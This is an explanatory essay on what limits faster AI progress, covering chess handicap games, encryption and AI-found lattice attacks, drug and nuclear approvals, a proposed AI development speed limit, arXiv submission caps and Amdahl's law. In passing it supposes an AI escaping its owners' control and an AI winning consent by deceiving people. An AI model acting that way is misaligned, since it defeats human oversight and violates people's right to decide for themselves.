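| Leela played without | Opponent | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
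| A knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes each, plus 10 seconds a move | Leela won 14, drew 2, lost 2 |
| A knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Leela won 14–2 |
| A rook | Nakamura | Blitz (3 minutes each, plus 2 seconds a move) | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| A queen | Nakamura | Bullet (even faster) | Drawn |

So in blitz, Leela's skill was worth more than a rook against Nakamura, even though he also had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. The result at queen odds probably overstates Leela's strength, because people make more mistakes when they have only seconds to think. The programs run on home computers, with up to 22 games at once on a single graphics card, according to the organiser of a prize challenge at different odds (Leela Chess Zero, 2026).

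The chess program Leela can win from a lost position only if its opponent makes a mistake. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes how Leela keeps the board complicated and slowly reduces its disadvantage until one serious error by the opponent makes the game close. Leela won 18 games in the tournament, mostly through deep complications that masters can usually work out if they have enough time. Nobody beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as scored by another chess program, and some people lost with 90 to 92%.

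Small error rates add up over a long game. If a player finds an adequate move 99% of the time, the chance of playing 40 moves without a mistake is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. If the player finds one 95% of the time, the chance is 13%. A stronger opponent can therefore gain by making the game longer or harder, and a weaker player who is ahead should simplify it, in chess usually by exchanging pieces.

No amount of skill can overcome every handicap. In chess, a player with only a king left can at best draw, because a lone king cannot checkmate.

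It is hard to say how many soldiers, factories or dollars superior intelligence would be worth. Understanding AI argues that chess is a misleading guide because its rules are simple and both players see the whole board, while generals and inventors work with incomplete information and learn by trial and error. A reader replied that chess has far too many positions to search completely, and that programs also play StarCraft, a war game with hidden information, better than almost everyone. So hidden information alone does not protect people. But those programs, like AlphaZero, learned from huge numbers of practice games, and nobody can practise a war that way.

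### A code that no computer can break

Codes are contests too, and one code, the one-time pad, is unbreakable. The sender and receiver share a key, which is a list of random letters as long as the message. The sender moves each letter of the message along the alphabet by the number of places given by the matching letter of the key, from 0 for A to 25 for Z. The message SELL becomes QZKB with the key YVZQ, and HOLD also becomes QZKB with the key JLZY.

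An eavesdropper who intercepts QZKB could try all 456,976 possible keys, but would only produce every possible four-letter message. Exactly one key turns each message into QZKB, and all the keys are equally likely. QZKB is therefore just as likely to appear whatever the message was, and seeing it tells the eavesdropper nothing. In symbols, for any message *M* and encrypted text *C*,

P(*M* | *C*) = P(*M*).

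Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that encryption can make the mutual information between a message and its encrypted text zero. By the data-processing inequality, no amount of thinking or computing can then extract anything about the message from the encrypted text. This limit is fixed and would hold even if P equalled NP.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy always needs this much key. Two people who want to exchange a terabyte of video must first securely share a terabyte of random key, and they can never use it again. During the Second World War, a Soviet agency printed some pages of its one-time pads twice. If two messages share a key, subtracting one encrypted text from the other cancels the key and leaves only the difference between the messages, which is far from random. American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 Soviet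 messages, which is consistent with Shannon's theorem because the reused pages supplied less key than perfect secrecy needs.

### Codes that rely on conjectures

Ordinary encryption reuses a short key, commonly 256 bits long, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. If a computer at room temperature erased a single bit for each key it tried, Landauer's bound implies that trying them all would take more energy than the Sun gives off in 10²² years. Trying every key is therefore impractical, but the security of ordinary encryption is still a conditional limit, because it relies on the unproven conjecture that no shortcut exists.

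RSA, which protects much of the internet, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. A large enough quantum computer could find them quickly. Nobody has built one, but cryptographers have been preparing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Many of these use lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point closest to a given spot is easy on a flat sheet of paper, but nobody knows a fast method that always works in hundreds of dimensions.

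The American post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make encryption more efficient but may also help attackers. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices written by an internal version of Claude. One presents a quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. The other three support the security of lattice encryption, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

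The attack is important mainly because of how slowly its cost grows. If *n* is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays the same, it takes about

*n*^*O*(log *n*)

steps. This is more than any fixed power of *n* but far less than the exponential growth that people had expected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, explains why the standards survive. They keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by adding components, so the slow growth in *n* doesn't apply to them directly. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, about 10³⁰¹, would fall far short of what the attack needs against their weakest versions. Older attacks would take much less work, and those are already out of reach.

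CIRG expects researchers to improve the new attack soon, but says it is unclear whether any improvement will make real systems easier to break. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence that these are secure. Failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists, but the failure is more informative when it comes from an AI that has just found a new attack on a related problem than from someone who has never found one.

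NIST (2026), which sets the American standards, announced on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in those standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote Anthropic as saying that the results have no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

In July of the same year, Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use.

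### Warnings about encryption in use

On December 2, ONCD, NSA and CISA, three American government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, jointly issued a separate warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that a discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

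Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on December 5 that each had found weaknesses in encryption algorithms while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither the companies nor the governments have named the algorithms. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the experts who could explain the problem are keeping quiet too. The public therefore knows that at least one conjecture behind today's encryption is weaker than people thought, but not which one or by how much.

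The American government wants organisations to switch to post-quantum methods faster. The security expert Bruce Schneier found this urgency surprising, because those methods are relatively new (Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). A newer method has withstood fewer years of attacks, so the evidence that it is secure is weaker. That is a reason to combine old and new methods, as CIRG encourages, but not a good reason to wait, because the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If the conjecture behind a method fails in 2035, anyone who stored messages encrypted with it in 2026 can read them, and switching to a new standard will not protect those messages.

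### How secure codes fail in practice

Shannon's theorem covers someone who has only the encrypted text. A spy can learn the message in many other ways.

In March 2025 senior American officials discussed planned air strikes in a group chat on Signal, an app with strong encryption. One of them had added a journalist to the group by mistake, so the journalist's phone correctly decrypted every message. Even a flawless one-time pad would not have prevented the leak. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches.

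Programming mistakes can also make encrypted systems vulnerable. In 2014 researchers discovered that OpenSSL, software that encrypted a large share of the world's web traffic, had been missing a simple check for two years. The bug, known as Heartbleed, let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. Attackers didn't need to break the encryption method, which was sound. AI has become very good at finding bugs of this kind, so even a moderately capable program may be able to get into a system whose encryption no intelligence could break.

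Repairs also depend on people. Basu and Sabin report that many organisations don't know which algorithms they use, and that some will have to replace physical equipment to change them.

Mathematics can support the claim that no AI could break a particular code, but whether an AI could learn the secret also depends on every person, phone and program that handles the secret before encryption or after decryption.

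### Contests between equals

When rivals have similar AI, their gains tend to cancel. In the chess rating formula, a player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A player who gains 400 points on an equal rival can expect to score 91%, but if both gain 400 points, each can still expect 50%.

The same thing happens in markets. Suppose a share costs $100 today and one trader's AI correctly predicts that it will be worth $120 tomorrow. The trader can buy it now and make up to $20. If every trader's AI makes the same prediction, they all try to buy, and the price jumps to nearly $120 before most of them can profit. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that some profit must remain, because otherwise nobody would pay for research and prices would stop being accurate. But that profit goes to traders who know something the others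 don't, and better AI gives a trader no advantage if everyone has it.

Gains that cancel out between rivals can still matter to others. For example, more accurate prices help investors put money into companies that will use it well. Rivals can also leave everyone worse off, as when two armies pay for better weapons and neither ends up safer.

Equally intelligent opponents may still be unevenly matched, because one may have a slower job to do. In cryptography, an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while defenders have to replace software and equipment everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027. Matishak and Martin report that US government agencies have until 2035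 to finish, though their most important systems have earlier deadlines. If rival AI systems find the same weakness on the same day, the slowest defenders will be exposed for years.

Rivals may not stay equal either. Ord points out that if AI systems speed up their own improvement, the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind will widen. If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable. Understanding AI predicts that power will stay spread out, because rocket companies know most about rockets and armies know most about weapons, and none of them will give that knowledge to a rival. This argument is good where private knowledge decides the outcome, but weaker in areas such as codebreaking, where mathematicians can do most of the work with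 public information.

### Getting past an opponent

An intelligent player can often escape a limit set by an opponent by exploiting the opponent's mistakes, as the chess engine Leela does. The benefit depends on how often the opponent makes mistakes and how serious they are, so this works well in blitz chess and not at all against a perfect checkers program.

A player can also escape a limit set by an opponent by changing the game. A gambler who faces a fair coin can play something else, and a company that can't undercut a rival's price can sell a different product. A player at matching pennies who hides a camera above the table will win every round. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the choices are secret. Anyone who relies on a game's value therefore has to check whether the opponent can change the game.

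Opponents can also make agreements, because in most real contests one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss. Suppose two companies are fighting in court over $10 million. Each has an even chance of winning and will spend $3 million on lawyers, so each can expect to end up with $2 million on average. Better AI lawyers on both sides would leave the chances even. If the companies settle and split the money before hiring lawyers, each gets $5 million. Countries in an arms race could save money in the same way, but each needs a way to check that the other is keeping its promises. This is a decision limit, because it lasts only as long as both sides choose to fight.

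In matching pennies, every penny one player wins comes from the other, so no deal can benefit both. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin and keeps it hidden, a superintelligence also has no mistakes to exploit. If it has to keep playing by those rules, it will break even on average, however long it plays.

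## Limits set by laws, approvals and public consent

A company with a safe and effective drug can't sell it until a regulator approves it, and a city with the money for a railway can't build it until the courts have heard from the people whose homes are in the way. These are mostly decision limits, set by people rather than by laws of nature. People could therefore change them, though doing so might take anything from one official's signature to decades of public debate.

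### Five limits that people call regulation

People use the word "regulation" for at least five kinds of limit, and different people control each of them.

| Kind of limit | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence an authority demands | Trials that show a drug works | The regulator, or the legislature if a statute sets the standard |
| Capacity to review | More applications than the staff can read | Whoever pays for the staff |
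| Fixed waiting period | The 30 days an American company must normally wait between applying to test a new drug on people and starting | The legislature or the agency |
| Consent of those affected | A patient's agreement to join a trial | Only those people, though the law decides whose consent is needed |
| Agreement among rivals | Companies that will slow down only if their competitors do | The rivals together, or a government that can bind them all |

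Regulators can change the evidence they demand, though they may take years to do it. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Four years later the agency adopted accelerated approval, which lets companies sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure thought likely to predict benefit, if they confirm the benefit afterwards. Patients get some good drugs years earlier, but also some that don't work. In 2011 the FDA used accelerated approval for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A larger trial had found no benefit by 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

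An agency's resources limit how quickly it can review applications. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. The typical time to approve a standard drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed some of the data.

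A government can abolish a waiting period overnight, but then people have less time to spot a mistake. In 1960 an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for thalidomide, kept finding it incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. By the end of 1961 doctors in other countries had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The first 60 days would have run out before then, but Kelsey's demand for better evidence kept the drug off the American market.

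A volunteer can consent to a trial in an hour, but nobody else can consent for them. In the Tuskegee study, American government researchers watched syphilis progress in about 400 Black men for 40 years without telling them what they had, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment. A country can withdraw its consent quickly. Germany's parliament voted to close the country's nuclear power stations less than four months after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Winning consent back can take much longer. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and 94% of voters rejected it again in 2011.

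More intelligence could help win consent, because a better explanation might persuade people sooner. Understanding AI argues that inventions need a lot of human help, and that people won't give it unless they understand what they are being asked to do and why. A very persuasive AI could also get people to agree by deceiving them, but that would violate the right that consent exists to protect.

Rivals can announce an agreement in a day but take years to make it binding. After scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, governments took 28 months to sign a treaty limiting the chemicals responsible. On September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI companies took nine hours to endorse a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. *Top AI builders are telling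 us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement by early December. If rivals drop such an agreement, each can move faster but can no longer count on the others to hold back.

### How the COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months

New vaccines often take about ten years to develop. Before COVID-19, the fastest was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. The United States authorised Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after the virus's genome was published, though the vaccine built on many years of earlier research.

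| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 11 | Chinese scientists publish the genome |
| March 16 | The first Phase 1 volunteer gets an injection |
| May 29 | Phase 2 begins, with 600 volunteers |
| July 27 | Phase 3 begins, eventually with 30,420 volunteers |
| August 11 | The US government orders 100 million doses |
| November 16 | First result: 5 cases of COVID-19 with the vaccine, 90 with the placebo |
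| November 30 | Final result: 11 cases with the vaccine, 185 with the placebo. Moderna applies for authorisation |
| December 18 | The FDA authorises the vaccine |

Companies usually finish one phase and study the results before they pay for the next. Moderna started Phase 2 and then Phase 3 while it was still following the first 45 adults in Phase 1. If the vaccine had failed, the company and its public funders would have lost the money they had spent on the later phases, and thousands of people would have taken it without benefit.

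Manufacturing began before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The American order was worth about $1.5 billion, and the doses would have been useless if the trial had failed. Some governments lost such bets. Australia, for example, had ordered 51 million doses of a vaccine that its developers abandoned in December 2020.

The FDA normally aims to decide on a new medicine within ten months of accepting an application, or six months under priority review. It authorised Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use 18 days after the company applied, because its staff put other work aside and because emergency authorisation requires less evidence than a full licence. The FDA granted the full licence in January 2022.

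Researchers still had to wait for infections, because they could judge the vaccine only after enough volunteers had caught the virus. By late November, 185 of the roughly 14,000 people analysed in the placebo group had fallen ill. If the virus had been a tenth as common, it would have taken more than two years to see as many cases among the same volunteers.

Researchers could have shortened this wait for natural infections by vaccinating a small group of young adults and then deliberately infecting them. Thousands of people offered to take part, but there was no reliable treatment if something went wrong, and the results would have revealed little about older people. British scientists did not infect the first volunteers in a study of this kind until March 2021. The wait therefore resulted partly from a decision about which risks volunteers should be allowed to take.

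The FDA also required at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the volunteers. It chose two months because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. Dropping this requirement would have saved Moderna at most two weeks, the time between its first result and its application, because most of the follow-up took place while the trial was waiting for infections.

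Two months of data from 15,000 vaccinated people could not reveal every harm. In 2021 doctors found that mRNA vaccines occasionally cause heart inflammation, including in about one in 10,000 teenage boys after a second dose of Pfizer's vaccine. They could detect this only after millions had been vaccinated. Researchers would have needed a far larger trial to find it beforehand, and by December 2020 COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day.

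### Recent cases of faster approval

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. The pilot lasts one year (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*), so the state doesn't have to repeal anything if it goes badly.

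Staging lets a regulator relax a rule as evidence comes in, but the evidence here is modest. By the no-failure rule, if 100 patients were treated without a serious injury, the regulator could be 95% confident that such injuries affect no more than about 3% of patients, or 0.6% after 500 patients without one. That may be good enough for acne creams, which rarely cause serious injuries, but it would be much too weak for a drug that can kill. Utah is extending the approach to other kinds of care. It had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two more new pilots, for refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

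The federal government wants to speed up the trials themselves. On September 30 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced SURPASS, a five-year programme that will pay teams to test new ways of running them. Owens (2026), in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*, reports that the programme is looking for trials without separate phases, analysis of results as they arrive, and automation of routine work. Daria Fedyukina, who manages it, sees "no reason" not to aim for a tenfold cut in the cost of developing a drug and at least a halving of the time. These are hopes, since the programme had only just begun to ask for proposals. Jensen (2026), in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials as Chinese competition looms*, reports that HHS is also considering ending the traditional phases altogether.

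Two weeks earlier, the FDA (2026) had opened a pilot to get drugs into their first human trials sooner. Outside institutions will help companies write and review the plans for these trials, as RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* describes. This adds review capacity without necessarily lowering the standard of evidence. Some delays will remain, however, according to *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026).

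Some doctors object to SURPASS because it could change the evidence itself. Doctors for America's *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026) warns that rare or delayed harms show up only in real patients. If researchers enrol fewer people or replace some of them with simulations, they may miss a harm until the drug is in wide use. The group also wants clear standards, set in advance, for when a model may replace human data. The objection is strong against smaller trials and simulated patients, but much weaker against automated paperwork, which doesn't reduce the number of people observed.

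Nuclear permits have sped up as well. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That December the commission's staff finished their safety review of a reactor that the company TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the planned 27. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to run the reactor and does not expect it to produce electricity before 2030, so the nine months saved are a small part of the whole project. An agency with too few reviewers must also either miss its deadlines or check less.

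### arXiv's cap on papers

Abundant intelligence can also lead institutions to add limits. Researchers post papers on the website arXiv before journals have reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check each one. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that AI has removed what used to be an obvious practical limit on how many papers one person could produce. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then two years to nearly double again, to 40,363. Those 40,363 papers led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

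On October 1, 2026, arXiv therefore limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the cap by taking turns to submit.

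Submissions rose again in October to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the author cap by, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

SocArXiv, a smaller site, went further. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to ease the pressure on its moderators. Such limits delay good papers along with bad ones. A researcher with three important results in October has to hold one back or find a co-author to submit it.

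The same could happen to any agency that reads applications. If AI lets companies file three times as many and the agency can't read them any faster, the queue will grow, even though each application took less time to write.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will bring change slowly. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. They expect adoption to take decades, even though methods can improve in months, because it depends on safety and on changes in organisations and habits.

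Where mistakes can kill, people wait to use a system until they trust it, and experience often justifies their caution. One of the essay's examples is a program that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

Organisations have to change before they get much from a new technology. Factory owners gained little when they replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work to suit, a change that took about 40 years.

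Habits change slowly too. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most of them used it rarely. According to the essay, workers used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Competition may force countries and companies to move faster. Owens reports that American officials are reforming drug trials partly because early trials are cheaper and faster in China. A country that keeps slow rules may lose the work to other countries. Companies face competition too, since a new firm can organise itself around AI from the start without waiting for an older rival to adapt. But competition rewards what customers and investors can see, and they can't easily see a side effect that will appear in ten years.

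Another reply is that AI can help with the approvals themselves. It already saves drug companies weeks in drafting documents, and in June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI tool called Elsa to summarise reports and help with reviews. Within weeks, some employees told CNN that it sometimes invented studies. Today's models are much better, and an agency could reasonably use them to find errors and missing data. But if companies also use them to write more applications, the time the agency saves may only be enough to handle the extra work.

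The adoption figures partly support both sides. Alexander Bick and colleagues, whose survey produced the 40% figure, found that generative AI's share of American working hours rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. If the share kept growing by the same proportion, it would reach half of all working hours in about 2030. That would be far faster than the electrification of factories, but two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and workers can use AI for an hour without their company reorganising around it.

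Software has changed much faster. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier it could hardly write one sensible line of code. Programmers can test code within seconds and seldom need a licence to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weaker for work that people can check at once and undo than for work where a mistake could injure someone and a professional must answer for it.

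Their argument also depends on AI users following the rules. Criminals don't wait for approval the way hospitals do, and neither would an AI that had escaped its owners' control. Slow institutions can therefore delay the benefits of AI more than some of its dangers.

### Which limits to keep

A limit that people have chosen to set may be worth keeping even if they could remove it tomorrow. For a safety rule, it helps to ask which mistakes it catches and whether something faster would catch them too. For example, paying to manufacture vaccines early put money at risk but did not weaken the evidence that they worked, while cutting the safety follow-up would have weakened that evidence and saved very little time.

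Delay also causes deaths, which people tend to notice less. A regulator who approves a harmful drug may face an inquiry, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know it existed. This is reason to suspect that some approvals are too slow, but it doesn't justify treating all of them as waste.

Consent needs a different test, because its main purpose is to let people decide for themselves, not to catch mistakes. A patient would still have the right to refuse a trial even if a superintelligence correctly predicted that they would benefit from it.

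### Amodei's proposal to add a wait

Some people want new waiting periods because AI is moving so fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wider control of the pace. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

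The speed limit would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If each generation of models did most of the work of designing its successor, and nothing useful happened during the wait, the number of generations a year would be at most 365 divided by the sum of the building time and the wait, both in days.

| Days to build each generation | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
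|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 a year | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 a year | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Almost none | No maximum | 6.1 | 4.1 |

The wait would barely slow development at today's pace, but it would slow it a great deal if AI began to improve itself very quickly. While the law held, models could not go through more than about four to six generations a year, however intelligent they became. The slowdown would be smaller in practice, because developers could keep working with the previous model. They might also release many small improvements, each too slight to count as "much stronger", so the law would need a good way to measure strength.

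David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big labs with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. This is a good objection to requiring audits and evaluators for every model, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which could apply only to the few companies that build the strongest models and would slow the leaders most. Exempting small models has a drawback too, because safety advocates worry that people can download them and remove their safeguards.

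Sacks also argued in September that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He is right, and Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

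Others accept the need for limits but don't want the companies to design them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it and questions whether the industry should police itself. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason for someone else to set the thresholds, though it doesn't make the rule bad.

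An American law would not bind laboratories in other countries. A foreign rival that built its models just as quickly but skipped a 90-day wait for each of four generations could gain almost a year. Amodei therefore also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. That coordination would need the consent of both governments.

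## Finding which limit sets the pace of a project

A drug company that could design a perfect molecule in an afternoon would still have to test it on patients, wait for regulatory approval and build a factory. The value of the faster design depends on how long the other steps take and which steps have to wait for others.

### Amdahl's law and the critical path

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation can't save more time than that part takes. The same is true of any job. If a fraction *p* of the time goes on work that becomes *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

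1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. However large *s* is, the result stays below 1/(1 − *p*). This is Amdahl's law.

Suppose a new medicine takes twelve years: four of discovery and laboratory work, seven of trials and one of review.

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery twice as fast | 10 years | 1.2 times |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 8.4 years | 1.43 times |
| Discovery instant | 8 years | 1.5 times |
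| Trials twice as fast | 8.5 years | 1.41 times |
| Discovery instant and trials twice as fast | 4.5 years | 2.67 times |

Doubling the speed of trials saves almost as much time as making discovery ten times as fast. The first doubling of discovery speed saves two years, and any further speedup, even to instant discovery, saves at most two more.

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps follow one another, but in most projects some run side by side. The critical path is the chain of steps that must happen one after another and takes the longest in total. The project can't finish faster than that chain. You can find it by listing the steps, noting which ones each step must wait for, and adding up the time along every chain.

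If the company needs five years to build a factory and can start once it has the molecule, the factory is ready in year nine, three years before approval. Building it faster would not bring the medicine out any sooner. But if the trials shrank from seven years to three, approval would come in year eight, a year before the factory could make the medicine. The critical path would then run through the factory. Anyone who shortens a step therefore has to work out the critical path again before deciding what to shorten next.

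### A medicine, stage by stage

Real figures give much the same answer. *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, gives typical durations for each stage of developing a successful drug, which add up to 13.5 years. The last column below shows how long the programme would take if one stage took no time.

| Stage | Years | Class of limit | Programme without it |
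|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | Unsolved problems, plus resource (laboratory work) | 9 years (1.5 times as fast) |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 | Resource and decision | 12.5 years (1.08 times) |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | Resource and decision | 12 years (1.13 times) |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | Resource and decision | 11 years (1.23 times) |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | Resource and decision | 11 years (1.23 times) |
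| Review and launch | 1.5 | Decision, plus resource (reviewers) | 12 years (1.13 times) |

By speeding up discovery alone, intelligence could again make the programme at most 1.5 times faster. The time Novartis takes to find a drug candidate has fallen by a third to a half. If the 4.5 years for discovery in the table were halved, the programme would take a little over 11 years.

None of the stages depends on an unproved conjecture, and none is fixed as a whole, but part of a trial can be. If regulators want to know what a drug does to people over a year, the trial has to last at least a year, however much anyone spends. Regulators decide whether they need to know that before approving the drug.

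These durations are for a drug that succeeds, and most drugs fail. Paul and colleagues put the chance of passing at 54% for Phase 1, 34% for Phase 2, 70% for Phase 3 and 91% for the final review, or about 12% for all four. A team that took one candidate at a time into trials, and started on the next only when the last had failed, would on average go through between eight and nine candidates and spend about 30 years on trials and reviews for each approved drug. If a better understanding of the disease doubled the success rate in Phase 2, the average would fall to about 18 years, even if each trial took as long as before. Companies test many candidates at once, so part of this gain would save them money rather than time. Still, a mind that chose better targets might do more for patients than one that designed molecules instantly.

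Faster laboratory tools have not been enough so far to make drug research more productive per dollar. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) cites the number of new American drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, which fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad takes this as evidence that good ideas become harder to find. Other causes probably contributed, such as stricter rules and the difficulty of improving on old drugs that already work well. But chemists learned to make and screen compounds far faster during those decades, so the decline also suggests that speeding up one step helps little when a different step is holding up the project.

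### Why proofs can go faster

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

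The agents worked for a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century for a single agent working without a break. They did this work in less than four days because they could pursue many ideas at once, drop the ones that failed, and check the result by computer. A drug company can also pursue many molecules at once, but it then has to wait for each one to be tested in patients.

The 88 hours may leave out some of the work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished research he did with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, the critical path began with that earlier research.

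On November 20 Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been thinking about since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, but checking it took only about a day. Lean's community certified it as correct on November 21, after several independent checks.

Suppose a proof takes ten years of thinking and one day of checking. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking could speed up the whole project by at most about 3,650 times, compared with 1.5 times for the medicine. The proof gains more because a computer can check it using only its premises and the rules of logic, without observing anything. Whether a drug works depends on unknown facts about human bodies, and researchers can learn many of them only by giving people the drug. A failed drug can also injure someone, so its makers need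 permission for each step, whereas a failed proof wastes only computing power.

Mathematics has slow steps too if the goal is for people to understand the proof. At ten seconds a line, one person would need over 20 years of full-time work to read 17 million lines. On November 25 someone posted a 76,000-line version, which would take about five weeks at that pace. Shortening the proof therefore removed most of the bottleneck.

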